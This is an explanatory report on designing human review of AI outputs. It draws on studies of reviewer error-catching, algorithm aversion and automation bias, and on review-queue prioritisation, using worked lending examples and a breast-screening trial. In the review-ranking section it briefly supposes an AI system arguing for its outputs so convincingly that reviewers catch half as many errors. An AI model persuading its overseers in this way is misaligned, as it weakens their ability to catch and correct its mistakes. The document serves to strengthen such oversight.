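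*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small study in which people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. In 11 cases they gave a correct answer after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those they had checked sources. Contradictions also helped, as when one person noticed that ChatGPT had given two dates for the same event, checked the details and reached the right answer. But in four of the 30 cases where people checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer. People who choose to open sources may already be more careful, which would make checking look more effective than it is.

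### Answer length and layout

Reviewers can miss an error even when the page contains everything they need to find it, if they don't compare the conclusion with the reasoning. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge AI answers to 15 short reasoning questions. In seven of the answers, the experimenters had left the reasoning intact but put an error in the conclusion, so a reader could find the error by noticing that the conclusion didn't follow.

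The estimated chance that a person would reject a wrong answer was 25% when the answer was short, 54% when it was of medium length and 31% when it was long. Length made little difference for right answers, of which people judged between 71% and 81% correctly.

This is weak evidence for an ideal length. All the answers were between 42 and 150 words, and only seven were wrong, so each length had an average of two or three wrong answers. The errors in the medium-length answers may have been easier to spot. Longer answers also took more time to read, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of effort or tiredness. It does show that adding detail doesn't reliably help. Friedman and colleagues suggest keeping the reasoning visibly separate from the conclusion so that a mismatch stands out.

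The layout of an explanation may also affect how well reviewers spot errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions to the same problems in six formats. Some solutions contained one planted error. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of correct solutions. With a plan followed by its execution, the format most people preferred, those figures were 57.1% and 19.2%.

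When a problem was broken into smaller questions, people found the faulty step 90.5% of the time, but they also raised the most false alarms, at 20.8%. Participants had rated this format best for locating errors. Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so the gap in false alarms between this format and plain steps is about three judgements. The gap in finding the faulty step is large enough to take more seriously, and is a reason to start with numbered steps rather than an elaborate structure.

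### What to show the reviewer, and when

The experiments tested some of the obvious remedies, but not all of them:

| Choice | What the evidence covers | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Source material first | People who opened sources often avoided errors; none of these experiments tested the order | Any decision that depends on a document |
| Own judgement before the AI's answer | The visual-puzzle study used this order, but for everyone, so it had no comparison group | Serious decisions that the reviewer can make unaided |
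| Arguments on both sides | Palod and colleagues tested it, with promising but uncertain results | Cases where a missed error costs far more than a wrongful rejection |
| A short explanation of every option | The LSAT study tested it, with a large benefit | Choices among a few options that the reviewer can check on the page |
| No explanation | Several experiments used it as the baseline | Cases where the reviewer has no way to check the explanation |

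Hiding explanations by default is risky because it can make reviewers less accurate. It didn't reduce accuracy in Marusich's experiment, but the LSAT students did far worse without explanations, and the exam candidates also did worse, by a smaller margin. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), a small study, 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust, and a model's step-by-step explanations improved their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%.

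Deciding before consulting the AI guards against automation bias, and experiments give this some indirect support. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by Palod and colleagues, found that "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think before they accept an answer, can reduce over-reliance. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* gives the example of requiring users to answer "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?"

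The first of Cohen's visual-puzzle studies shows what may happen when reviewers decide before seeing the AI's answer. Its 27 participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation, so the explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. When the AI disagreed with them, the least confident participants switched to its answer 82% of the time, and the most confident switched 36% of the time. Deciding first will therefore protect a confident reviewer more than a hesitant one, but it will also make a confident reviewer who is wrong harder to correct.

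For a large loan that the system proposes to refuse, the bank could combine these choices in one sequence:

1. The analyst sees the application, payslips and bank statements, without the AI's answer.
2. They record a provisional decision and the fact that settles it, such as "severance payment covers the ten-month gap".
3. The screen then shows the AI's decision and the figures it used.
4. If the two disagree, the analyst reads a short case for each side, in numbered steps, with every factual claim linked to the passage it came from.
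5. They open the passage that decides the matter and record what it says.

In the severance case, the analyst would already know about the payment when they read that the applicant has no income. If they read the explanation first, they might have to change their mind when they saw the file. None of these studies tested the whole sequence. It also takes longer than reading a paragraph and clicking "agree", so the bank should reserve it for decisions where the possible loss justifies the time. For a small overdraft, the bank could show the AI's answer beside the one or two figures that determined it and leave out the argument.

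An organisation that uses a second AI model as a reviewer also has to decide whether to show it the first model's explanation. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 assess forecasts of a household's electricity use, with and without written explanations. The explanations didn't make the models' assessments more accurate on any of five tasks, and they appeared to make the models worse at flagging forecasts based on abnormal data. Every judge was a language model, so the study can't show how people would react. But its results are a good reason to give an AI reviewer the original data without the first model's explanation.

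## Responding to users who distrust the system

Reviewers miss errors if they believe all of the system's explanations, and overturn correct decisions if they believe none. Distrust also affects people who never review anything, such as customers who won't accept an automated decision and staff who stop using the tool. Organisations tend to tell them all that a person will check the output. Whether this helps depends on who distrusts the system and why.

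### Three people who might distrust a refusal

In the German bank's severance case, the applicant, the front-desk adviser and the risk analyst might all distrust the system, but their distrust means different things:

| Who distrusts it | Is the distrust evidence of an error? | Is it a barrier to use? | Does it help with checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Sometimes, because he knows facts that the file lacks | Only if he can go to another bank | Yes, if he can say what is wrong and somebody looks |
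| The adviser who uses the tool | Sometimes, if she has seen it fail on similar cases | Yes, because she may ignore it or work around it | Only if she reports what she has seen |
| The analyst who reviews its decisions | Hardly, if he felt it before opening the file | Rarely, because reviewing is his job | Yes, until he starts rejecting correct decisions |

Distrust is most useful when it is specific. If the applicant says "it counted my severance payment as nothing", a clerk can quickly check that. An applicant who says "I don't want a computer deciding this" may have a fair objection to how the bank makes decisions, but he has given no reason to think this decision is wrong. Refused applicants also have a motive to distrust correct refusals, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of the number of errors.

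### Why people abandon an algorithm after a mistake

**Algorithm aversion** is the tendency to prefer a person's judgement to an algorithm's even when the algorithm is more accurate. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2014) found that people were especially averse to an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. This is because people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake, according to a doctoral thesis abstract quoted in djplaner's *Overcoming algorithm aversion (by making it protean)*.

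Suppose an adviser sees the system wrongly refuse two of 40 applicants and a colleague wrongly refuse four. She may stop using the system but keep asking the colleague.

This is partly reasonable, because the colleague can learn from a mistake, whereas a system with a fixed rule will repeat it for every similar applicant until somebody changes the rule. That justifies distrusting the system on severance cases, but not ignoring its other decisions.

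Algorithm aversion is also far from universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that people rely on algorithms every day for web searches, films and travel. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) reports that, in their experiments, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's judgement and their own, and among people with forecasting expertise. A bank's experienced analysts might therefore be less willing than its customers to follow an algorithm's advice.

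### Letting people adjust the output

Letting people change an algorithm's output can reduce their aversion to using it. In a 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming algorithm aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. Across three studies, people chose the algorithm considerably more often if they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This was true even when they could make only very small changes.

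Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people and a different task. Participants used the weather and the time of day to predict how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. They made 20 predictions and could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. They had access to a model that they knew was off by 80 bikes on average.

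| What participants could do | Share who chose the model | Average error, in bikes |
|---|---|---|
| Use the model's figure unchanged, or ignore the model | 51.1% | 128 |
| Change its figure by up to 50, or ignore the model | 73.9% | 110 |
| Change its figure by any amount | No choice offered | 100 |

Letting people adjust the model's predictions led more of them to use it and reduced the average error, but all three groups still did worse than the model alone. By a rough calculation, if the model's error on these predictions was 80, the people in the first group who ignored it must have been off by about 179. If those who ignored it in the second group did equally badly, the people who used and adjusted it were off by about 85. Their adjustments made the predictions slightly worse on average, but did much less harm than ignoring the model would have done.

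Bohlen and colleagues also showed some participants charts of how the model used each piece of information. Among people who had a choice, 63.9% of those who saw the charts chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Having some control over the result seems to have mattered more to people than seeing how the model worked.

### More uptake, less accuracy

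Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, measured how accuracy changes when people adjust advice they have already accepted. In autumn 2021, 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, read short profiles of other people and predicted how well each had done in a maths test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. The experimenters had picked human estimates almost identical to the model's and told the students that both sources were equally accurate, with an average error of 15 to 20 percentiles.

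Students who had to accept the model's estimate as it was chose the model 66% of the time, so they showed little sign of algorithm aversion. Students who could adjust the estimate chose the model 7 percentage points more often and reported more confidence in their predictions.

But the adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Sele and Chugunova found that the students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and tended to change them by less when they did. This was true of both the model's estimates and the human ones, presumably because nothing in a short profile showed which estimates were far off. The students also changed the model's estimates less often than the human ones, although the estimates were nearly the same.

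These results can be reconciled with the earlier finding that people performed better when they could adjust, because the alternative to adjusting was different. In the bike study, people who rejected the model fell back on their own guesses, which were much worse. The ETH students who couldn't adjust the estimate used it unchanged, so they didn't incur that loss.

A lender can work out which case it is in. Suppose its advisers are wrong on 12% of applications when they decide alone, its system is wrong on 5%, and they use the system for half of 1,000 applications. The system then makes 25 errors and the advisers make 60, for a total of 85. If letting advisers adjust the system's decisions raises use to 70%, the total falls only if fewer than 7% of the adjusted decisions are wrong. At 6% there are 78 errors, and at 9% there are 99. If use rises only to 57%, the error rate for adjusted decisions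 must stay below about 5.9%, so the adjustments can add less than about 0.9 percentage points to the system's 5% error rate.

Review can therefore increase acceptance of the tool while making decisions worse. A manager who tracks only how many staff use the tool, or how confident they feel, will see an improvement whether decisions get better or worse.

An employer that can require its staff to use the system would still go too far if it never let them change the output. The bike-rental participants saw the same information as the model, so they had little to add, but an adviser may know about a severance payment that the form has no field for. Letting her correct the inputs and have the system recalculate would be safer than letting her change the score to whatever feels right. None of these experiments tested that arrangement, so the lender would have to find out whether it also wins acceptance.

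### Sceptical and trusting reviewers

A reviewer's distrust is useful if it leads to more careful checking. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of greenhouse-gas emissions in company reports. The experimenters had written the figures themselves to control which ones were wrong. Each person checked ten figures, and the analysis counted the last seven, four of which were wrong.

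A week earlier, 1,230 of these people had answered six questions about their attitude to AI and automation. The more sceptical half missed fewer errors than the more favourable half and were more accurate overall, but they rejected more of the correct figures. The link between a favourable attitude and lower accuracy remained after Beck and colleagues allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Because attitudes can't be assigned at random, sceptics may still have differed in other ways that helped them.

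The mix of figures also favoured the sceptics, because more than half were wrong. Suppose a sceptical reviewer catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 20% of correct outputs, while a trusting one catches 60% and wrongly rejects 10%. With four wrong figures out of seven, the sceptic judges 80% of outputs correctly and the trusting reviewer 73%. If only 5% of outputs are wrong, the sceptic still judges 80% correctly, but the trusting reviewer reaches 88.5%. At these rates, the sceptic makes fewer mistakes only when more than a third of the outputs are wrong. A lender might still prefer the sceptic if a missed error costs far more than a wrongful rejection.

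Sceptical users also needed subject knowledge to judge some figures correctly. People caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Only 21% of people accepted one correct figure, which looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that emissions from electricity can be counted in two ways. Scepticism would make someone without that knowledge more confident in rejecting it.

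Three of Beck and colleagues' other results are useful for managing reviewers:

- When people had to supply the right value for every figure they rejected, they rejected fewer figures. They let more errors through but also spoiled fewer correct figures, and overall accuracy hardly changed.
- A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no clear difference, perhaps because it was only 75p.
- People who saw three wrong figures at the start treated the next seven much like people who had started with three correct ones.

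Given the first result, a manager might be able to restrain a reviewer who rejects too much by asking for the right value when rejecting an output, but this would be a mistake with a reviewer who already approves too readily. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the outputs and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting an output doesn't create more work for the person rejecting it.

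The third result seems to conflict with research on algorithm aversion, which finds that people become less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. But nobody told these participants which figures were wrong, and they couldn't stop using the AI. Their situation differs from that of an adviser who learns from an angry customer that the system was wrong.

The participants who had not taken the attitude survey, over half the total, performed much like those who viewed AI favourably. An organisation that recruits reviewers without regard to attitude may therefore get people who trust the system too much. Beck and colleagues recommend a mix of attitudes among reviewers. If the organisation already knows how many errors each reviewer catches and how many correct outputs each one rejects, those figures are a better guide than a questionnaire.

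### Whether correcting errors creates distrust

Reviewing a system's output might itself make people distrust the system, since they spend most of their effort on its mistakes. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tested this in three experiments in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. In the first, 107 people checked three rounds of 30 photographs in which a system had supposedly marked every human face. Some only said whether the marks were right, while others also had to delete wrong marks and draw the missing ones. The system was right 80% of the time in every round, regardless of the feedback people gave.

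According to the abstract, giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy where there was an objectively correct answer. The tests in this experiment support only part of that. There was no significant effect on trust, and the effect on perceived accuracy was borderline (p = 0.050). People who corrected the marks did think, more than the others did, that the system had got worse over time. The abstract's stronger claim rests mainly on an earlier study by the same team, which reused some of that study's data here.

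Everyone in the first experiment, whether or not they corrected marks, thought the system was less accurate in the third round than in the first. Half of the participants had heard that it was learning from their answers, but this made no difference.

In the other two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, a system sorted passages from textbooks into history and computer science. Some participants could change the list of words that best explained each choice, and the selection of those words is partly a matter of opinion. Giving feedback affected neither trust nor perceived accuracy. This time, participants thought the system was improving, although its accuracy again stayed at 80%. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting plain mistakes makes errors more memorable, while discussing reasons brings people closer to the system's way of thinking. The tasks differed in other ways too,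 so this is only a plausible explanation.

In both settings, people misjudged a trend. A reviewer who says the system "has got worse lately" may be reporting a real change or just a run of memorable errors, and only a record of the system's accuracy can show which. Regularly showing reviewers that record would also give them a better guide than memory.

### What a reviewer's presence does for trust

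Human review might matter to people affected by a decision even if it corrects few errors. Zarifis and Cheng (2024), in *How to build trust in answers given by Generative AI*, surveyed 442 people in France about AI answers to financial questions. Some questions were specific, such as whether one stock usually pays a higher dividend than another, and others were vague, such as "how can my investments make me happier". Human oversight was associated with more trust for both kinds of question, with no significant difference in strength, while a human-like manner was associated with more trust only for the vague ones.

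The survey can't show that adding oversight would make people trust the answers more, because it only compared opinions that people gave at the same time. Those who rated oversight highly also tended to rate transparency highly, with a correlation of about 0.94, so the two ratings are hard to separate. Experiments provide better evidence. Laux cites a 2021 study by Aoki in which people initially trusted an AI system more if they heard that a person was involved in the decision.

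In-Mind describes the evidence for this effect as strong and lists several reasons for it. People expect a human reviewer to prevent bad outcomes, consider their circumstances, explain the decision, be open to persuasion and take responsibility. Even a purely symbolic reviewer may make an unfamiliar process feel more normal.

Some of these expectations are good reasons for human review. An applicant who distrusts a refusal because nobody has heard his side has a legitimate complaint, which a more accurate system wouldn't resolve. He needs a person who will listen to him, read his severance agreement and be able to change the decision, whether or not the refusal is correct. This is also why the law often gives people a right to ask for human review.

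One argument against using human review to reassure users is that a reviewer's approval can increase trust without improving the output. In-Mind describes a hypothetical hospital where doctors approve treatment plans from an AI tool called DocBot. Patients may trust a plan more because a doctor approved it, even if the doctor can't explain it or has no authority to change it. They may then ask fewer questions than they would about a fully automated plan, even though their care is no better.

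It can be hard to tell from outside whether officials review a system's outputs carefully. Catalonia, in Spain, uses a system called RisCanvi to predict which prison inmates will reoffend. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, staff see its assessment first and then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. They agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions prove right. An inmate might be reassured to hear that an official reviews every assessment. But the high rate of agreement doesn't show whether officials review the assessments carefully or merely approve them, because most may be low-risk assessments that are correct.

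The two arguments are compatible if the organisation is honest about what its reviewers do. A bank could tell applicants how long an analyst usually spends on an appeal, whether the analyst can reverse the refusal, and how often that happens. If the bank would be embarrassed to publish those facts, the trust it gains by mentioning human review is probably unwarranted.

### Building distrust of the reviewers into the organisation

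Laux proposes that institutions should distrust their overseers too, because people may lack the competence for the job or have bad incentives. The idea comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's account of democracy. Citizens can trust a democratic government partly because its rules assume that officials may fail, and so provide elections, courts and limits on power. Laux condenses those rules into six principles for the oversight of AI. A lender might apply them as follows:

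| Principle | What the lender would do |
|---|---|
| Justification | Show by testing that its analysts catch errors before it relies on them |
| Periodical mandates | Change the outside auditor every few years |
| Collective decisions | Have three people decide disputed cases |
| Limited competence of institutions | Keep the team that audits the analysts separate from them, with powers of its own and no others |
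| Justiciability and accountability | Let applicants appeal, and hold reviewers responsible for negligence |
| Transparency | Publish what the reviewers do, how well they do it and whether they use AI themselves |

The principles can conflict. A new auditor is less likely to be lenient with a familiar client but also knows less about the client's systems, so Laux suggests combining rotation with a minimum standard of competence. Groups can cancel out individual biases but can also amplify shared ones. Laux expects the principles to counter bad incentives more reliably than incompetence.

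Laux also argues that two people are almost always too few to gain from pooling their judgement, and would add a third. This argument applies when a group has to agree on an answer, since two people who disagree can't reach one, but not when either reviewer alone can stop an output.

Laux derived these principles from political theory and didn't test them. They are meant mainly for public bodies, whose decisions people often can't avoid by going elsewhere. A small firm could hardly afford all six. Testing the reviewers and offering a real appeal would probably be the best to start with, because they directly address the risk that a reviewer reassures people without checking anything.

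### Finding the reason before choosing a response

An organisation that adds review as soon as someone expresses distrust may pay for checks that miss the problem. It should first find out what the person distrusts:

1. Ask for an example. "Which decision was wrong, and what did the system get wrong about it?"
2. Check the example against the original documents, without relying on the system's explanation.
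3. If the system was wrong, search for other cases with the same cause and correct those too.
4. If it was right, or if the person has no example, ask what would change their mind.
5. Choose the response that fits the reason.

| Reason for the distrust | Response |
|---|---|
| The system makes a particular kind of error | Correct the system, and review that kind of case until the correction works |
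| The person remembers an error that no longer occurs, or overestimates how common errors are | Show the system's record on similar cases, including its remaining errors |
| The person affected has had no chance to be heard | Offer an appeal to someone who can change the decision |
| Nobody knows how often the system is wrong | Review a random sample to find out |
| The person objects to any automated decision of this kind | Offer a human decision where the stakes or the law justify it, and otherwise say plainly that there isn't one |

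Evidence shown to users who distrust the system has to include the system's failures. Zarifis and Cheng warn that too much trust in financial advice may backfire, because unrealistic expectations lead to greater disappointment later. Research on algorithm aversion suggests that users may then lose more trust in the system than they would in a person who made the same mistake.

Suppose 12 of the lender's 30 advisers have stopped using its system. Five of them describe refused applicants who were living on severance pay or parental benefits. The lender checks the files, finds the advisers are right, adds a field to the form and reopens every past refusal that shows an income of zero.

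Four other advisers remember a fault that the supplier repaired last year, so the lender shows them how the system has handled similar cases since. Two say that refused customers complain of having nobody to talk to, so the lender gives those customers a named analyst to appeal to. The last adviser is sure that her judgement is better than the system's. She may be right, so for the next six months the lender records her decision before she sees the system's, and later compares both with how the loans turned out.

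None of these reasons requires a person to check all 1,000 decisions a week. The lender should have an analyst check refusals that show no income until the new field proves reliable, because errors are common in those cases and the analyst knows which document to ask for.

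## Setting review rules when conditions combine and reviewers are few

The lender could send an analyst every refusal that shows no income because those cases were few and could be identified by a single condition. Most organisations have several conditions. Some outputs meet two or three at once, and staff may not have time to review every output that meets at least one. The organisation then needs a rule for combining the conditions and deciding which outputs to review first.

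### Three ways to combine the conditions

**Any one condition triggers review.** This rule is easy to explain and audit, and it works well if reviewers can check everything it flags. If it flags 400 outputs and reviewers have time for 150, it gives them no way to choose. They will probably take the outputs in order of arrival, which gives an unclear request about a £10 refund the same priority as a £20,000 payment.

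**Each condition adds points to a score,** and reviewers start with the highest scores. Adding is the wrong arithmetic because the expected loss is the error probability multiplied by the cost of an error. Suppose each condition is worth one point. A £100 output that is ambiguous and rests on an unknown source gets two points, while a £20,000 output with neither problem gets one for its high stakes. Reviewers would check the £100 output first, although they could lose only £100 even if it were certain to be wrong. Points work better if each one stands for a doubling of either the error probability or the loss, because each added point then doubles the expected loss.

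**Ranking by expected net gain** applies the cost rule to each kind of output: r × s × L − (1 − r) × f × L − k. Reviewers start with the largest gain and stop when time runs out or the gain reaches zero. This makes the best use of their time if the estimates are right, but one wrong estimate can misplace a whole group of outputs.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, compares similar formulas for a different purpose: predicting how much reviewer time a patent application or academic paper will need from things a computer can count, such as claims and pages. Simply multiplying the counts would let a very short text cancel out a huge number of claims, so Naito treats any count below the median as if it were the median. That is sensible for reviewer time, but the cancelling is correct for expected loss, because an error that would do almost no harm isn't worth finding, however likely it is.

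### An invented example with 1,000 outputs

Suppose an organisation's AI system produces 1,000 outputs a week. Reviewers catch 60% of errors and wrongly override 1% of correct outputs, and each review costs £15. Wrongly overriding a correct output costs as much as an uncaught error.

| Kind of output | Number | Error probability | Loss per error | Net gain per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 600 | 1% | £100 | −£15 |
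| Unknown sources | 250 | 8% | £500 | £4 |
| Ambiguous | 100 | 15% | £500 | £26 |
| High-stakes | 50 | 3% | £20,000 | £151 |

Staff have time to review 150 of the 1,000 outputs. If they review the ambiguous and high-stakes outputs, they gain about £10,100. If any condition triggers review, 400 outputs are flagged, and reviewing the first 150 to arrive gains about £4,200. Reviewing 150 outputs chosen at random gains about £300.

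Reviewing all 400 flagged outputs would gain about £11,200, of which the last 250 reviews add only £1,100. Reviewing the 600 routine outputs as well would lose £9,200, reducing the total gain to about £2,000.

The high-stakes group comes first only because the reviewers rarely override a correct output. If they overrode 2% of correct outputs instead of 1%, each high-stakes review would lose £43, and the 150 reviews that looked best would together gain nothing. The organisation should measure how often its reviewers override correct high-stakes outputs before it relies on this ranking.

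Persuasion can have the same effect. If the system argues for each high-stakes output so convincingly that the catch rate halves, each review loses £29. A points score would move the output up the queue because of its persuasive wording, but the organisation ought instead to change what the reviewer sees first.

In the table, each output meets at most one condition. Reviewing an output that is both ambiguous and high-stakes, with a 15% error probability and a £20,000 loss if it is wrong, gains about £1,600. That is nine times the combined gain from reviewing one output that is only ambiguous and one that is only high-stakes, so the organisation should look for these combinations first.

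The ranking also assumes that all reviews take the same time. If they don't, the organisation should rank outputs by net gain per hour of review. If the hourly cost is the same, a high-stakes output should come after one with an ambiguous input when its review takes more than about four times as long.

### Asking the requester instead of reviewing

The 60% catch rate is optimistic for ambiguous outputs, because a reviewer who sees only the original request may have to guess what it means. At a 30% catch rate, the gain per review falls from £26 to about £3, so ambiguous outputs rank below those with unknown sources.

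Asking the requester to clarify is usually better. If a question costs £3 in staff time and delay, and the reply cuts the error probability from 15% to 3%, each question saves £60 in expected losses, or £57 after its cost. Asking about all 100 ambiguous outputs saves a net £5,700. Reviewing them afterwards would no longer be worthwhile.

This also frees 100 reviews. If reviewers spend them on outputs with unknown sources, they gain another £440, and the total for the week rises from £10,100 to about £13,700. Alternatively, the organisation could do 50 reviews instead of 150 and give up only that £440. An organisation that seems short of reviewers may therefore be asking too few clarifying questions.

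### Why legally required reviews come first

Suppose 20 of the routine outputs are decisions that the law requires a person to take part in, or to reconsider because someone asked. The ranking puts these reviews last, at −£15 each, but the organisation must do them first regardless of what it gains, then rank the other outputs for the remaining 130 places. This reduces its total gain by about £820.

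The −£15 may be misleading. If the £100 leaves out what a refused applicant loses, the review may be worth its cost.

Requests for review arrive unevenly and often have deadlines, so the organisation should reserve some review slots for them and give unused ones to the next outputs in the ranking. It also can't rush the required reviews, because rushed reviews might not count as meaningful human involvement.

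### When outputs grow faster than reviewers

AI can increase the number of outputs much faster than an organisation can train reviewers. Naito starts from the point that if properly reviewing every output would take more time than reviewers have, some outputs go unreviewed or each gets less attention. Naito cites research on patent examiners who had fewer hours per application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

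A more accurate system may not solve this problem. In Naito's example, AI helps developers send an agency three times as many applications, and better screening halves the agency's error rate. The agency still gives 1.5 times as many harmful approvals as before.

In the invented organisation, the same change would raise the number of errors before review from about 43 a week to 64. It would also change the ranking. With an error probability of 1.5% instead of 3%, a high-stakes review loses £32, because the same reviewers now spoil too many correct outputs for each error they catch. Hiring more reviewers of the same standard wouldn't help with high-stakes outputs, so the organisation would need better reviewers or fewer outputs.

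Hiring also delays overload by less than it seems to. If capacity stays fixed and the workload grows at a rate g each year, the team becomes overloaded after ln(capacity ÷ workload) ÷ ln(1 + g) years. A team with twice the capacity it needs, facing 30% growth, has about 2.6 years. Doubling the team adds another 2.6 years. Doubling it again adds the same amount at twice the expense. Halving the growth rate to 15% extends the original 2.6 years to five without any hiring.

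Naito therefore proposes limiting what enters review, without anyone judging its content:

- Each person, with a verified identity, may submit only so many items in a period.
- The institution fixes its reviewers' hours, for example at 100 a week, and unfinished items wait.
- Anyone who exceeds the limit, or submits something unusually long or complex, has to spend time on each extra item, for example by waiting at an office.

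Naito includes waiting at an office only to show that such a burden is possible, and doesn't recommend it, because it is hard on people with disabilities and those who live far away. The limit on hours protects the quality of each review, but the excess work moves into the queue, which keeps growing for as long as work arrives faster than reviewers can finish it.

In Naito's simulation, these measures delayed overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. Most of the growth rates are assumptions, and the advantage disappears in most runs if submitters learn within about six years to write items that look simple but take long to review. Even with all the measures, reviewers could handle only half of the demand by year ten in the median run.

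The argument is strongest for patent offices, courts and journals, which can't control how much people send them. A company that reviews its own AI's work can have the AI produce less. For example, it can limit its payment agent to as many unusual payments a day as the finance manager can properly check. The others must wait rather than go through unchecked. Waiting works better for a supplier's invoice due next month than for a mortgage application, where delay can do harm.

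### Showing reviewers where to look

An organisation can also get more from its reviewers by pointing them to the likely error. The November 2026 simulation in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* estimates how much this might save on US food benefits. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits must pay part of the benefits themselves, so many want a second person to check cases before any money goes out.

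The simulation compares three ways of directing those checks. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by their risk of error, and reviewers search whole sections, such as earned income, in the riskiest files. In the second, an AI system reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a payslip that doesn't match the recorded wage. The third combines them. Reviewers check the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search the riskiest of the cases that have no flags.

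Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, risk ranking brought 25 below that level, AI flags brought 19 and the combination brought 26. Where both risk ranking and the combination succeeded, risk ranking took about seven times as much reviewer time at the median.

That ratio depends heavily on assumptions that nobody has tested on real files. The simulation assumes that searching a section takes ten minutes and corrects its errors half the time, while checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time. If searching a section also worked 80% of the time, risk ranking would take only 2.8 times as much reviewer time. The figures also leave out the cost of building the AI system.

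In one variation, risk ranking cost three times as much as the combination even when the ranking showed exactly which cases contained an error, because reviewers still had to find the error. A note that the income field is zero but the bank statement shows a large deposit may therefore help the lender's analyst more than a very accurate risk score.

Even a better AI model can't flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned if it only reads the applicant's file. In Massachusetts, flags alone left the state above 6%, and reviewers had to search unflagged cases to reach the target.

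### How a system's settings change who gets reviewed

A small technical change can redirect the whole queue, as Yorke (2026) found in *Beyond accuracy*, a study of how public bodies might use AI to sort text. GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics. Yorke compared eight setups, differing in details such as whether the prompt included examples or asked for reasoning first. Their accuracy against human-chosen topics ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%.

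Yorke then applied the same review rule to each setup, flagging any answer with a confidence score below 0.99. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. Under the default setup, the rule flagged 36.0% of answers, and 83.6% of the unflagged ones were correct. When the model reasoned step by step first, the rule flagged 0.9%, and only 68.7% of the unflagged answers were correct. Roughly calculated, the rule caught about 240 of the 365 errors in the default setup but only about six of the 378 in the step-by-step setup.

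Part of the reason may be that, when reasoning came before the answer, the software measured the model's confidence in a word of the reasoning instead of in the final topic. The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. But a prompt change can almost empty a review queue without affecting overall accuracy, so an organisation should compare the share of outputs flagged before and after every change to its system.

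Flagging disagreements between setups would have caught only some of the errors. All eight setups agreed on 908 questions, but their shared answer differed from the human one on 191 of them (21%). Some of those 191 questions reasonably fit two topics, so not all are clear errors.

### Sending high-risk scans to two readers

Breast screening provides some of the best real-world evidence on using an AI score to direct reviewers. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each scan. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which AI helped decide how many radiologists read the scan.

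*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the second procedure. The AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each score. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read each of the others. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. They knew the score, but they looked at the scan before seeing any marks the AI had placed on suspicious areas.

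The first two rows of the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The other rows are the trial's final results, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in January 2026.

| | With AI | Two readers for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
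| Cancers found later, between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who got the all-clear | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and without increasing false alarms. The trial mainly tested whether using AI would lead to more cancers appearing between screenings. The rate of these cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. Even an 18% increase would be within the 20% that the researchers had decided in advance to accept, but the result doesn't establish that AI reduced these cancers.

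The trial also can't separate the effect of assigning readers from the effect of the marks and scores they saw. An organisation that copied only the assignment method might save as much labour without catching more errors. Because a radiologist read every scan, the results don't support releasing low-risk outputs unchecked.

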